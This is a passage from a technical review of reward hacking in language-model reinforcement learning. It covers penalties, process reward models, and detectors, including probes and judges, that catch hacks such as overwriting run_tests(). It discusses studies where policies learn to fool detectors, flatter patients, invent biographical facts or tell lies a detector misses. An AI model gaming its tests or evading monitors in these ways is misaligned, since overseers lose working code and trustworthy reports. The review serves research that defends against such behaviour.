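It also uses the chi-squared divergence, which penalises large increases in rare behaviour far more heavily than KL does. For the earlier move from an even split to 90% and 10%, KL was 0.37 and chi-squared is 0.64. If a policy instead raises a rare behaviour from one step in 10,000 to one in 10, KL is about 0.6 and chi-squared is about 100.

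*Correlated Proxies* (2024) estimates this distance with a network that learns to tell the two policies apart. In every environment tested, penalising differences in occupancy gave a higher true reward than penalising differences in action probabilities, and chi-squared often did better than KL. However, the distance doesn't show whether a new behaviour is a hack or a real improvement. On a hard coding problem, the reference policy may write correct solutions even less often than it overwrites tests, and the penalty would then discourage an increase in either.

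*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* avoids some of this drawback by applying a KL penalty only to the prompt, which leaves the policy's answers unconstrained. The policy and the reference model each predict the next token at every position in the prompt, and the penalty grows as their predictions diverge. The idea is that a model learns to hack partly by coming to represent the task differently. On three tasks where ordinary training led to hacking in up to 100% of cases, the penalty kept the rate below 3%, and accuracy on the real task stayed the same or improved.

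Further tests support that explanation. Altering the model's activations while it read the prompt gave a better combination of low hacking and high accuracy than altering them while it answered. Swapping prompt activations between models could transfer hacking or reduce it. The method also has no detector for the policy to evade. It is less clear how well the method would work when the chance to hack appears only midway through a long task, in a file or error message the policy finds after reading the prompt.

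### Penalties written during training

All these distances are general-purpose. The evolving penalties that Baldo and colleagues tested in counselling and creative writing, under the name Dynalize, target particular habits instead. The reward is

reward-model score − 0.5 × (number of active penalties the answer triggers)

Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers, along with their scores and labels showing which ones training is about to reinforce. It can add one penalty at a time, and only for a pattern it finds in answers to at least two different prompts. A penalty lapses once none of the sampled answers triggers it.

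The habits were often harmless in a single answer. In counselling, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60% when the policy trained on the reward model alone. In creative writing, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The table shows the external benchmark scores during 200 steps of training.

| Task and reward | Highest score | Score at the last step |
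|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Stopping the uncorrected runs at their peaks would have given 3.69 and 58.9. The penalised runs did better than that even at their last step, so the penalties achieved more than early stopping could. Both penalised runs also finished somewhat below their peaks, so the penalties slowed over-optimisation but didn't end it.

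Another option is to fix the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated from their reinforcement-learning curve that retraining it at regular intervals should help, with a benefit that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Baldo and colleagues tried one round, in which they added about 15,000 comparisons, based on the habits they had discovered, to the original 30,000 or so and trained a new policy against the new reward model. The benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the habits that appeared were new. The old and new reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons, at 78.5% and 78.6%.

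## Are step-by-step scores better as rewards or as judgements of finished work?

Process reward models (PRMs) can catch faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Developers can use the step scores to rank finished solutions, choose which solutions the policy trains on, or form part of the reward. Most of the direct evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check the answer and people can usually agree on whether a step is valid.

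### Early results in mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of supervision on grade-school problems from GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter language model. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, when it was right, how often human annotators found a mistake in the reasoning. One solution with such a mistake claimed that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the right number of face masks.

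The researchers trained a process reward model (PRM) on about 9,900 human labels for individual steps, and an outcome reward model to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer. For each test problem, the policy generated 96 solutions, and the researchers chose among them by majority vote or with a reward model.

| How the policy was trained | What chose the solution | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
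|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitated human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitated human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Same, then trained with the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Same, then trained with the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

Models rewarded for right answers got about as many right as models trained to imitate human solutions, but their reasoning was faulty much more often. Using the PRM only to choose among finished solutions greatly reduced both wrong answers and faulty reasoning. Using it in training as well reduced wrong answers by another 1.2 percentage points but made no clear difference to the reasoning. The reasoning figures are uncertain, because the 3.5% error rate could be anything from 0.5% to 6.5% depending on how many annotators had to agree on a mistake.

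Training mattered more when the policy gave a single answer, with no choosing afterwards. In that setting, training with the PRM reduced wrong answers from 41.1% to 34.4%. During this training, the policy wrote 96 candidates for each step, the PRM picked one, and the solution continued from there. The policy then learned to imitate the chosen steps, so the PRM's scores weren't a reward in the usual sense. As in MONA, an earlier step got no credit for the scores of later ones.

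The outcome reward model did just as well, although it was trained only on labels for final answers. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with final-answer labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a valid step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this result may not carry over to other fields. In mathematics, bad reasoning rarely produces a right answer, but a model that manipulates users may well get good ratings.

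The best-known result in favour of process supervision came from OpenAI the following year. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) report that their "process-supervised model" solved 78.2% of a set of problems from MATH, a harder benchmark. That model was the PRM, which chose one solution to submit from up to 1,860 written for each problem by a fixed solver based on GPT-4. They deliberately left reinforcement learning out of the study, so the solver was not trained by rewarding its steps.

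"Let's Verify Step by Step" trained a process reward model (PRM) on about 800,000 human step labels. The PRM estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these estimates. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of about 0.82. If one of them drops to 0.1, the score falls to about 0.08, so a single bad step can give a long solution a low score. On 234 recent exam questions in science and mathematics, using the PRM to choose among 100 solutions per question gave 72.9% right answers, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

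The PRM's lead on MATH grew with the number of candidates, which is good evidence that selection alone could not easily exploit its errors, at least among solutions from a policy that had never trained against it. Lightman and colleagues go further, claiming that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better. Their experiment supports this for training a judge but doesn't test what happens when a solver trains on the judge's scores.

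Both studies are dated, since they tested models far weaker than today's, but they are still the usual citations for process supervision. Their strongest results come from judging finished work.

### Why DeepSeek left step scores out of training

DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing a reasoning model and gave up on them. Its report on the model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives three reasons. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, the report claims that a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the process.

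The report grants that PRMs are good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but concludes that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning didn't justify using them. It gives no measurements to support this, and it says the failure doesn't prove the approach can't work. Its evidence is the experience of one capable team, which isn't enough to support the word "inevitably".

Other researchers saw the same kind of failure. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that policies trained on PRM scores wrote nonsensical text or added unnecessary steps. The researchers reduced the problem by limiting the rewards so that the policy couldn't keep raising its total reward, though they tested only models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

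A scorer can also rank attempts well but be unsuitable as a reward, because a ranking compares different attempts at the same stage, while a step reward compares different stages of one attempt. For example, if scores tend to rise as attempts get longer, the ranking at step 50 is unaffected, but a policy rewarded for each rise would learn to prolong its attempts. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes a scorer that predicts whether a coding agent will succeed from the first part of its attempt. The researchers scored one attempt at each of 500 software tasks every ten steps, up to step 100. They concluded that the scorer works for comparing attempts of equal length but not as a general process reward.

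### One PRM, blended or used as a filter

Comparisons between studies can't separate the quality of a PRM from the way researchers used it. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) used the same PRM in two ways while training the same policies. In one, they added its average step score, multiplied by 0.8, to the reward for a right answer. In the other, they used the PRM only to select which finished solutions the policy would train on.

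The researchers wanted to address right answers reached through bad reasoning. In a sample of 2,000 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, the language model Claude judged that 26% of the right answers contained a flaw. In one problem, the solver had to find the minimum number of weighings needed to identify a counterfeit among four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. Its solution started by weighing the two lightest coins against the two heaviest, which shows nothing because the sides would differ anyway, but it still gave the correct answer of two.

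The filter, called PROF, works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight solutions to a problem, and a program marks each answer right or wrong.
2. The PRM scores every step, and the algorithm averages the scores for each solution. Solutions with only one step, or with 30 or more, get a large deduction.
3. The algorithm separates right answers from wrong ones and decides how many of each to keep, for a total of four, as evenly split as possible.
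4. It keeps the right answers with the highest averages. One version picks the wrong answers at random, and another uses the PRM to pick those too.
5. The policy trains on the four remaining solutions, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

If five of the eight answers are right, the algorithm keeps the two right answers with the best reasoning scores and two of the three wrong ones. The right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones get −1, whatever the PRM's exact scores were. The PRM still affects the weights by screening answers, but it can't make a wrong answer count as right.

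The paper says the version that filters both right and wrong answers keeps the wrong ones with the weakest reasoning, but the printed formula would keep those with the strongest. This probably matters little to the main result, because the researchers found that most of the benefit came from filtering the right answers.

The table shows average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, with plain GRPO as the baseline.

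| Starting model | GRPO, no PRM | PRM blended into reward | Right answers filtered | Both groups filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

For every model, blending did worse than using no PRM, and filtering the right answers did better. Filtering both right and wrong answers gave the best result on the 7-billion-parameter model but did worse than plain GRPO on LLaMA. The 1.8-point gain on the larger Qwen model was also uneven. Accuracy rose by 6.5 points on one competition benchmark, AMC23, and fell by 3.1 on another, AIME24.

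Under blending, the policy's output became almost deterministic, and its solutions kept getting longer. The policy had learned to write verbose, repetitive steps that raised the average score. Suppose the PRM gives four steps scores of 1.0, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.2, for an average of 0.6. If the policy adds twelve trivial restatements that score 1.0 each, the average rises to 0.9 even though the faulty steps are still there.

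GRPO can magnify such small gains. Suppose all four attempts in a group are wrong, three have an average PRM score of 0.50, and the fourth, which is padded, has 0.58. The blended rewards differ by only 0.064, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the padded attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73. Training then strongly reinforces a wrong solution. With the filter, all four wrong answers get the same reward whatever their PRM scores, so their advantages are zero.

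The comparison is a little unfair to blending. The filter penalises very long solutions, but the blended reward apparently had no such penalty, even though it failed through padding. Ye and colleagues also took the weight of 0.8 from earlier work. Their results are strong evidence against adding an average step score to the outcome reward, but they don't rule out more careful step rewards.

Filtering takes more computation than plain GRPO because the policy writes twice as many solutions as it trains on, and the PRM has to score them all. The researchers estimate that training on a solution takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass. If writing and scoring a solution each take one unit, plain GRPO with four solutions uses 4 units for writing and 12 for training, or 16 per problem. The filter uses 8 for writing, 8 for scoring and 12 for training, or 28 per problem. In a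 comparison with matched computation, both methods wrote 16 solutions, but GRPO trained on all of them and the filter kept eight. The filter still did better by almost two points.

In another experiment, the researchers applied the filter to a method that trains only on right answers. Writing eight solutions instead of four raised the average score from 35.3 to 37.8, and filtering the eight down to four raised it to 39.3. More than half of the total improvement came from writing more solutions.

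The filter also improved the reasoning slightly. Claude found flaws in 8% of the correct answers from the policy trained with GRPO and 6% of those from the filtered policy. If those rates are comparable with the earlier 26%, outcome training alone removed most of the visible flaws.

The filter can also be over-optimised. When the policy generated more solutions but still trained on only four, accuracy rose and then fell. With more candidates, the filter selects solutions with more extreme PRM scores, much as best-of-n does. Accuracy took longer to fall when the PRM filtered only solutions with correct answers.

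### Designs that make step rewards work

A filter can only select from solutions the policy already writes. If the policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, 1,000 attempts will include a right answer only about 0.1% of the time. A step reward can help before the policy has found a right answer, by reinforcing attempts that get part of the way.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, studied this in deliberately simple settings. They trained models to produce a particular line from a film, rewarding only the full line. A model that started with about a 3.5% chance of producing it eventually learned it, while one that started at about 0.5% never did. For mathematics, they used a single competition problem and had a language model give partial credit for any of five parts of the known solution. They conclude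 that sufficiently dense and correct rewards can teach behaviour that the starting model almost never produces. But correct rewards are hard to provide, and they could do so because they were grading one problem whose solution they already knew.

Several designs try to make step rewards useful when the scorer is less reliable. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues that a step's reward should be how much it changes the probability of reaching a right answer, so a true but useless remark earns nothing. The paper measures this change with a separate "prover" policy, which tries to finish the solution from before and after the step. If the policy being trained fails from both points, its own success rate shows no progress, but a better prover might succeed 20% of the time before the step and 60% after it, for a reward of 0.4.

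When used to search among candidate solutions, scorers trained this way were more than 8% more accurate than outcome reward models and 1.5 to 5 times as efficient. The paper also reports better exploration in reinforcement learning. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) uses a similar measure of progress as a filter when a model learns from a teacher's guidance on its own attempts. A good measure of progress can therefore serve as either a reward or a filter.

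Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the way that reinforcement learning usually adds up step scores. Under their method, PURE, a solution is only as good as its worst step. That step and everything before it get the worst score as their credit, and later steps get zero. Here is how the two rules treat a four-step solution with an error in its third step:

| Step | PRM score | Credit under a sum | Credit under the minimum |
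|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.7 |
| 3 | −0.7 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Summing the step scores gives the most credit to the first step, and the policy could increase its reward by adding similar steps. In one of the researchers' training examples, the early steps were preliminary thoughts that scored well, and the attempted solution scored badly. Training on the sum taught the policy to keep producing preliminary thoughts and never solve the problem. Using the minimum step score doesn't reward padding, because extra good steps can't raise the lowest score.

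In experiments on three small Qwen models, training on the sum of step scores collapsed almost immediately. Training on the minimum step score matched the results of rewarding right answers in about 30% as many training steps, a counterexample to the view that PRMs are useful only for ranking. But the best model also had verified answers for 10% of the problems, and some policies still wrote solutions with only one step or none. The researchers had to change the baseline to handle the one-step solutions. In some runs, long, repetitive solutions that the answer-checker wrongly accepted ruined training within five updates.

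The sign of a step score affects what the policy can exploit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that a step is correct. This reward is never positive, so adding steps can't raise the total. Ten steps with a probability of 0.98 each total about −0.20, while one such step scores about −0.02. Summing these rewards discourages padding, but it may encourage the policy to skip steps or pack several into one.

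PRIME avoids step labels. According to the textbook, its implicit process rewards come from outcome labels and the policy's own attempts. It trains a second language model so that the log of the ratio between its probability for a whole solution and a reference model's predicts whether the answer is right. That log ratio is a sum over tokens, so each token's share can serve as its reward. Developers can keep updating the scorer on new attempts as the policy changes, which addresses one of DeepSeek's complaints about labelling. Cheng and colleagues point out that these methods still rely heavily on verified answers. Ye and colleagues add that such scorers lack accurate step scores to learn from.

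*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) extends the case beyond mathematics. It trained agents to analyse data and found that adding process rewards beat both outcome-only rewards and imitation, reaching 78.7% on one benchmark and 64.8% on another. The outcome-only policy's output became too predictable. Its entropy, a measure of variety, fell to about 0.12 after 200 steps, and its reward stopped rising. With process rewards, entropy stayed around 0.18 and the reward kept improving. The reverse happened under blending in *Beyond Correctness*, so step rewards don't inherently make variety collapse.

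*ARBOR* (2026) adds process scores to the rewards of search agents, using general criteria that a pairwise comparison can apply to any query. The scores are meant to help when every attempt in a group earns the same outcome reward. GRPO gets no training signal from such a group, so the process scores give the attempts different rewards. In the earlier example, that kind of difference reinforced a padded wrong answer. Whether the scores help or harm depends on how well the scorer can compare failures, and a policy keeps producing new kinds of failure as it trains.

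### What a step reward can and can't change

Developers might hope to add a step reward that speeds up training but can't lead the policy astray. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that one family of rewards has this property, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They give each state a number, called its potential and written Φ (phi). The added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

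γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is again the weight on later rewards. With γ at 1, the policy earns the difference when it moves to a state with higher potential and pays it back when it moves to a lower one. Over a whole trajectory, everything cancels except the last potential and the first. If every finished state has a potential of zero, each trajectory from the same starting point gains the same amount, −Φ(start). The same cancellation works for smaller values of γ.

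According to the theorem, adding this reward never changes which policies are best. Conversely, any added reward that doesn't have this form changes the best policy in some environment.

The coding task shows what this means for reward hacking. Suppose it has only three states: start, planned and finished. A policy that plans and then writes honest code passes the tests 40% of the time, so it earns 0.4 × 3.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.7 on average. A policy that overwrites the tests earns 3.5, and it can do so with or without planning first. Set γ to 1, give the planned state a potential of 2, and give the other two states zero. Compare this with a plain bonus of 2 for planning, which the policy never has to pay back:

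| Route | Task reward | With potential-based reward | With plain bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then write honest code | 1.7 | 2 + (1.7 − 2) = 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Overwrite the tests at once | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Plan, then overwrite the tests | 3.5 | 2 + (3.5 − 2) = 3.5 | 5.5 |

The potential-based reward leaves every total unchanged, so overwriting the tests is still the best policy. The plain bonus makes honest work better than overwriting the tests immediately, but the best policy is now to collect the bonus for planning and then overwrite them.

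A penalty can fix this. If a detector subtracts 3 points whenever it flags an overwrite, planning and then overwriting earns 2.5, so honest work scores best at 3.7. But planning and then overwriting still earns 5.5 if the overwrite is disguised and the detector misses it.

A step-level reward term that is guaranteed not to change the best policy can't remove a hack when that hack is the best policy. To remove it, the term has to change which behaviour earns the most reward, and training will then optimise for the term's mistakes as well as its correct judgements.

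The guarantee covers only the best policy, which a real training run may never reach. Earlier feedback might help a policy learn honest solutions before it finds a hack, although this only delays the problem if training continues for long enough. The guarantee also requires every finished state to have the same potential. If a finished program with overwritten tests had a potential of −3, the step rewards would no longer cancel out and would amount to a penalty on the outcome. Finally, the guarantee fails if training ignores later rewards, as MONA does, because later step rewards then can't offset what the policy gained from an earlier step.

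The theorem also helps explain the effect of rewarding progress. When a language model writes a step, the new state is the old text plus that step. Progress is therefore the change in the prover's chance of success, which serves as the potential. If training credits each step with all later progress, the total is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the chance of success at the start. This spreads the outcome reward across the steps, which can make learning easier but can't correct a faulty definition of success. If success means passing run_tests(), the step that overwrites the function raises the chance of success to 100% and earns a large reward for progress.

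The theorem doesn't limit PURE in this way, because the minimum of several step scores isn't a difference between potentials. PURE can give a right answer with bad reasoning a lower reward than one with good reasoning, which a reward for progress towards the right answer can't do. It can also reward mistakes that the PRM scores highly, and the policies that only thought, or wrote almost nothing, had learned to make some of them.

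The remaining option is to make the step judgement harder to fool. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned PRM with programmed checks on each operation, based on the operation's declared input and output types. These checks need no step labels, and a policy can't pass them through plausible wording. But they cover only what the developers have specified. A function that should return a sorted list can return an unsorted one and still pass a type check, and a fake run_tests() can have the same type as the original.

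## Penalising flagged trajectories compared with discarding them

Penalties and screening both stop a flagged hack from earning its full reward, but they put different pressure on the policy.

In the earlier group of four attempts, one was correct, two failed and one overwrote a test. Wong and colleagues' default penalty lowers the overwrite's advantage from +1 to −0.58. A harsher rule could set the flagged reward to 0, which would lower the advantage to about −0.81.

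The size of the penalty matters more on a hard problem, where the other three attempts all fail. If a flagged overwrite keeps 0.5 points, it ties with the honest failures. All four rewards are then equal, so every advantage is zero and the penalty has no more effect than screening would.

| Treatment of the overwrite | Its advantage when another attempt succeeds | Its advantage when the others all fail |
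|---|---|---|
| Missed by the detector | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Flagged, penalty of 3.0 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Flagged, reward set to 0 | −0.81 | −1.73 |
| Flagged, screened out | 0 | 0 |

Both methods reinforce hacks that the detector misses, but a penalty can offset those misses by making flagged hacks less likely. In the group with a correct solution, a penalty of 3.0 makes overwriting less likely on average if the detector's recall is above 63%, and setting the reward to 0 does so above 55%. Screening can offset the misses only by reinforcing correct solutions, so the policy has to find some.

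### When honest work pays better

The same reasoning gives a rough test of whether a penalty is large enough. In the coding task, if overwriting always passes the tests and all the code compiles, the average rewards are

hacking: 3.5 − penalty × recall

honest work: 0.5 + 3 × solve rate − penalty × false-positive rate

Honest work therefore pays better when

penalty × (recall − false-positive rate) > 3 × (1 − solve rate)

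Wong and colleagues consider a detector that is right 90% of the time, whether or not the attempt is a hack. With a penalty of 3.0, hacking earns an average reward of 0.8. Honest work earns about 1.25 on average if the policy solves 35% of the problems, roughly its success rate when hacking starts to spread. The table applies the same calculation to the error rates they measured before training for their probe and for a judge, the language model Qwen3 235B.

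| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Solve rate needed, penalty of 3.0 | Solve rate needed, penalty of 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 20% | Any |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 36% | Any |
| Probe, low threshold | 88% | 39.7% | 52% | 3% |
| Probe, middle threshold | 51% | 9.6% | 59% | 17% |
| Probe, high threshold | 13% | 0.8% | 88% | 76% |

The policy initially solved about 20% of the training problems. On these figures, a probe-based penalty of 3.0 was too weak from the start, even if training didn't reduce the probe's accuracy. The judge-based penalty was close to the break-even point. Problems also vary in difficulty, so a penalty that works on average may still leave hacking with a higher expected reward than solving the problem on the hardest ones.

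Screening has no such break-even point, because the hacks it misses always pass and honest work sometimes fails. Under screening, higher recall slows the spread of hacking but doesn't reverse the incentive to hack.

Two experiments suggest that the solve rate matters. Wong and colleagues trained on problem sets that the policy initially solved 20%, 38% or 49% of the time. Without a detector, every run on the hardest set ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest. Hacking also started about 70 steps later on the easiest set. Doubling the length of the runs on the easiest set to 800 steps made almost no difference, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

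*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) tested the same idea more directly by limiting how many correct attempts could contribute to each update, with limits from 50 down to 10 out of 256 attempts. The lower the limit, the sooner hacking took over. Because the problems themselves didn't change, this is better evidence that a scarcity of rewards for correct attempts causes the switch to hacking.

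### Two comparisons of penalties and screening

Wong and colleagues first compared the methods in December 2025, in a smaller version of their coding experiment with 200 training steps and three runs per setting. Without a correction, the trained model hacked about 79% of the time on test problems. In another 14% of cases, it solved the problem but also overwrote the tests.

With perfect labels, penalties kept hacking at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Both methods also produced models that were better at programming than models trained without the loophole. The researchers hadn't expected this and couldn't fully explain it.

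With imperfect detectors, hacking rose above 20% in four of the screening runs but in only one of the penalty runs. However, penalties harmed learning more. At the same detector accuracy, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3).

The researchers attribute the drawback of penalties to how GRPO spreads a reward over a whole answer. When a detector wrongly flags an honest solution, a penalty discourages everything in it, including the good code, whereas screening only discards the solution. But when a detector flags more than half of all attempts, screening leaves much less to train on, and the few hacks the detector misses have more influence on the update.

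The one failed penalty run used simulated labels that were right 90% of the time. As hacking spread, its average reward settled at 0.8, above the 0.5 for an honest failure, so training kept reinforcing hacking on problems the policy couldn't solve. A penalty of 4.0 would have reduced the average to −0.10. That would probably have stopped the spread, but it would also have penalised honest trajectories more heavily when they were flagged by mistake.

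Penalties did much worse in the larger 2026 study, which used 400 steps and ten runs per setting. Simple probe and judge penalties failed in most runs. The policy ended up only slightly better at coding than before training with the judge penalty, and slightly worse with the probe penalty. Screening also did worse than in earlier work. Even with perfect labels, hacking emerged in four of ten runs, because the screen kept correct programs that also overwrote the tests.

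The studies probably differ most in their probes. In the first study, the researchers trained the probe on examples of test tampering written by models that had already learned to hack. When they used this probe for a penalty, no run ended in hacking, although the probe's accuracy during training was only 80%. In the second study, the researchers trained the main probe on other kinds of deception, such as flattery and deliberate underperformance. This is a more realistic test, because developers rarely have examples of a hack they haven't yet discovered.

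A further experiment in the second study supports this explanation. The researchers collected hacks from three uncorrected runs, trained a probe on them, and repeated the runs with a penalty based on that probe. None of the repeats ended in hacking. This would be impractical for most developers, because they would have to complete a failed run before they could correct it.

The two studies also used different judges. The first used Claude Haiku 4.5, which was only about 50% accurate during training but caught about 85% to 95% of the hacks. Penalties based on this judge gave some protection, while two of the three runs that used it for screening ended in hacking. The judge in the second study raised far fewer false alarms but caught only 67% of hacks on the validation data. The second study also allowed twice as long for hacking to appear. Three runs per setting were too few to estimate a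 failure rate, and neither study isolates the effect of each change.

### How strongly to apply the detector

Wong and colleagues then varied the strength of the correction. They compared three ways of using a detector: screening, a fixed penalty for each flagged attempt, and a penalty proportional to the detector's score. They also tried penalties of 1.5, 3.0 and 6.0 points and different thresholds for flagging an attempt. To compare these settings, they divided the average penalty by the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps, before hacking appeared.

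Fewer runs ended in hacking or collapse when this ratio was larger (correlation −0.65). Small or infrequent penalties did nothing to prevent hacking, and the policy learned to hack without first becoming harder to detect, as the break-even calculation would predict.

Stronger penalties also tended to damage the probe more, though the correlation was weak (−0.24). The researchers measured the damage by running the probe on the same text twice, once with the original model's activations and once with the trained model's. A lower score with the trained model's activations meant that training had changed what the probe was measuring. With screening, the scores didn't drop at all. Hacking still appeared in some of the screened runs, because screening doesn't correct the mistakes a probe makes from the start.

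The best argument for discarding flagged trajectories is that it seems to leave a probe working, although it is a weaker correction than penalising them. Judges, which read only the policy's text, showed no similar benefit.

A penalty can also be large enough to outweigh the task reward. With a proportional penalty of up to 6.0 points, 40% of runs collapsed, meaning the share of correct answers fell to less than half its original level without any ordinary hacking. When a detector penalises most attempts, including honest ones, giving up can yield a higher reward than trying to solve the problem.

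Damage to the detector isn't always visible in the policy's behaviour. One run used a low threshold, so the probe flagged about 60% of attempts at the start. Every flag was false, because the policy never hacked. By the end, the probe flagged almost nothing, which would have looked like an improvement to a developer who saw only the training record. But its recall on a fixed set of known hacks had fallen from 89% to 48%.

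### The same advice on other tasks

Based on these results, Wong and colleagues recommend a low threshold that catches most hacks, even if it also produces many false flags. They also recommend easier problems, a more capable judge, and screening rather than penalties when the detector is a probe. They tested this advice on two other tasks.

In the first, the model answers patients' medical questions, some of which suggest a wrong diagnosis. It earns 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient's mistake. With a strict threshold, the probe caught only 18% of the flattering answers, and the simple penalty had no effect. A lower threshold caught 75% but also flagged 48% of honest answers.

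Despite all those false flags, the redesigned correction, which combined the lower threshold with screening and easier questions, reduced flattery by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the flawed reward. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. The redesigned judge penalty reduced flattery by 23.2 points with no loss of accuracy.

The second task was to write short biographies. The reward gave too much weight to the number of facts, so the model learned to make them up. The probe caught only about 30% of the hacks as they began to spread, and the redesigned probe correction reduced hacking by just 9 points. Screening and easier prompts made the results slightly worse, so the advice doesn't hold for every task.

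A stronger judge with a lower threshold reduced hacking in the biographies by 86.2 points, which eliminated it by the researchers' definition. That definition covered only extreme cases, in which a biography had many facts and the subject's Wikipedia entry supported fewer than 20% of them. The penalty raised the average share of supported facts from 11% to 32%, but the biographies were still less accurate than those from a model trained on the intended reward, which reached 49%.

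### Errors without a pattern

The break-even calculation treats a detector's misses as random. Real detectors tend to repeat the same kinds of mistake, and training can make the attempts they misjudge more common. To measure the difference, Wong and colleagues flipped a random share of perfect labels to create detectors that were right 90% or 70% of the time but had no consistent weakness.

These simulated detectors prevented hacking and preserved coding skill at least as well as real detectors with the same or higher accuracy. The judge was 86% accurate before training, but its accuracy fell by 43% in the runs the researchers examined. Another judge, GLM 5.1, was 85% accurate before training, yet the policies trained against it solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against the first judge. Accuracy on a fixed set of examples is therefore a poor guide to how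 well a detector will work in training.

In an extreme example, *HACKTRACE* (2026) gave a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests and subtracted ten times a detector's score, which ranged from 0 to 1. One detector, based on simple word statistics, started with an AUC of 0.96, meaning that a randomly chosen hack scored higher than a randomly chosen honest attempt 96% of the time. By step 240, its AUC was 0.14, and 46% of the attempts that passed were hacks. The penalty could reach ten times the task reward, but it barely reduced the reward for a hack that scored close to zero. A separate probe that was not used in the training run still flagged 96% of the hacks.

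Penalising the chain of thought carries a similar risk, as Baker and colleagues (2025) found in the OpenAI experiment that Kokotajlo was responding to. Baldo and colleagues tested evolving penalties, which are one way to deal with detectors that go out of date, and found that the benefits held up in multi-turn conversations.

### Lie detectors that choose the training labels

A detector can also affect training indirectly, by influencing the preference labels used to train a reward model. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies a case in which careful human checking is expensive and cheaper raters prefer a convincing lie to the truth. The paper introduces a set of about 65,000 questions, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, a company's chief financial officer asks an app about problems with its recommendations,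 and the deceptive answer conceals a recent incident.

They trained a lie detector on a model's activations using 5% of the examples, then used it to help label the rest. A truthful answer earned 1 point, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2. Lying therefore scored best whenever the detector reliably missed it. This made the test harsher than the coding task, where a hack and a correct solution earn the same.

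If the detector missed lies at random, a lie would score 2 − 3 × recall on average, so honesty would score higher once recall passed one third. Cundy and Gleave could vary recall from about 35% to 99.8% by accepting more false positives, so even their lowest setting was around one third. But a policy that learned to tell only the kinds of lies the detector missed would score 2 points every time, regardless of average recall.

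GRPO sometimes produced models that lied more than 85% of the time without detection, but it produced honest models when recall was high enough or the KL penalty was strong enough. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, kept deception below 25% at realistic levels of recall.

DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, while GRPO generates new ones and reinforces those that score well. GRPO therefore has many more chances to find a lie that the detector would miss. Exploring less makes DPO safer but limits what the policy can learn. Cundy and Gleave note that methods which generate new answers usually perform better.

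A strong KL penalty helps only if the reference model is honest. The researchers trained the reference model on the answers labelled as preferred, so its honesty depended partly on the detector. According to their labelling formula, about half of the preferred answers would be lies if the detector had 35% recall, compared with fewer than one in five at 90%. Recall therefore affects both the reward and the model that the KL penalty keeps the policy close to.

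The starting models had also already been trained to be honest, so a less honest model might give worse results. The detector read the original model's activations, which training the policy couldn't change. That removes one way Wong and colleagues' probes lost accuracy, but GRPO still sometimes produced undetected lies.

### A penalty based on the model's activations

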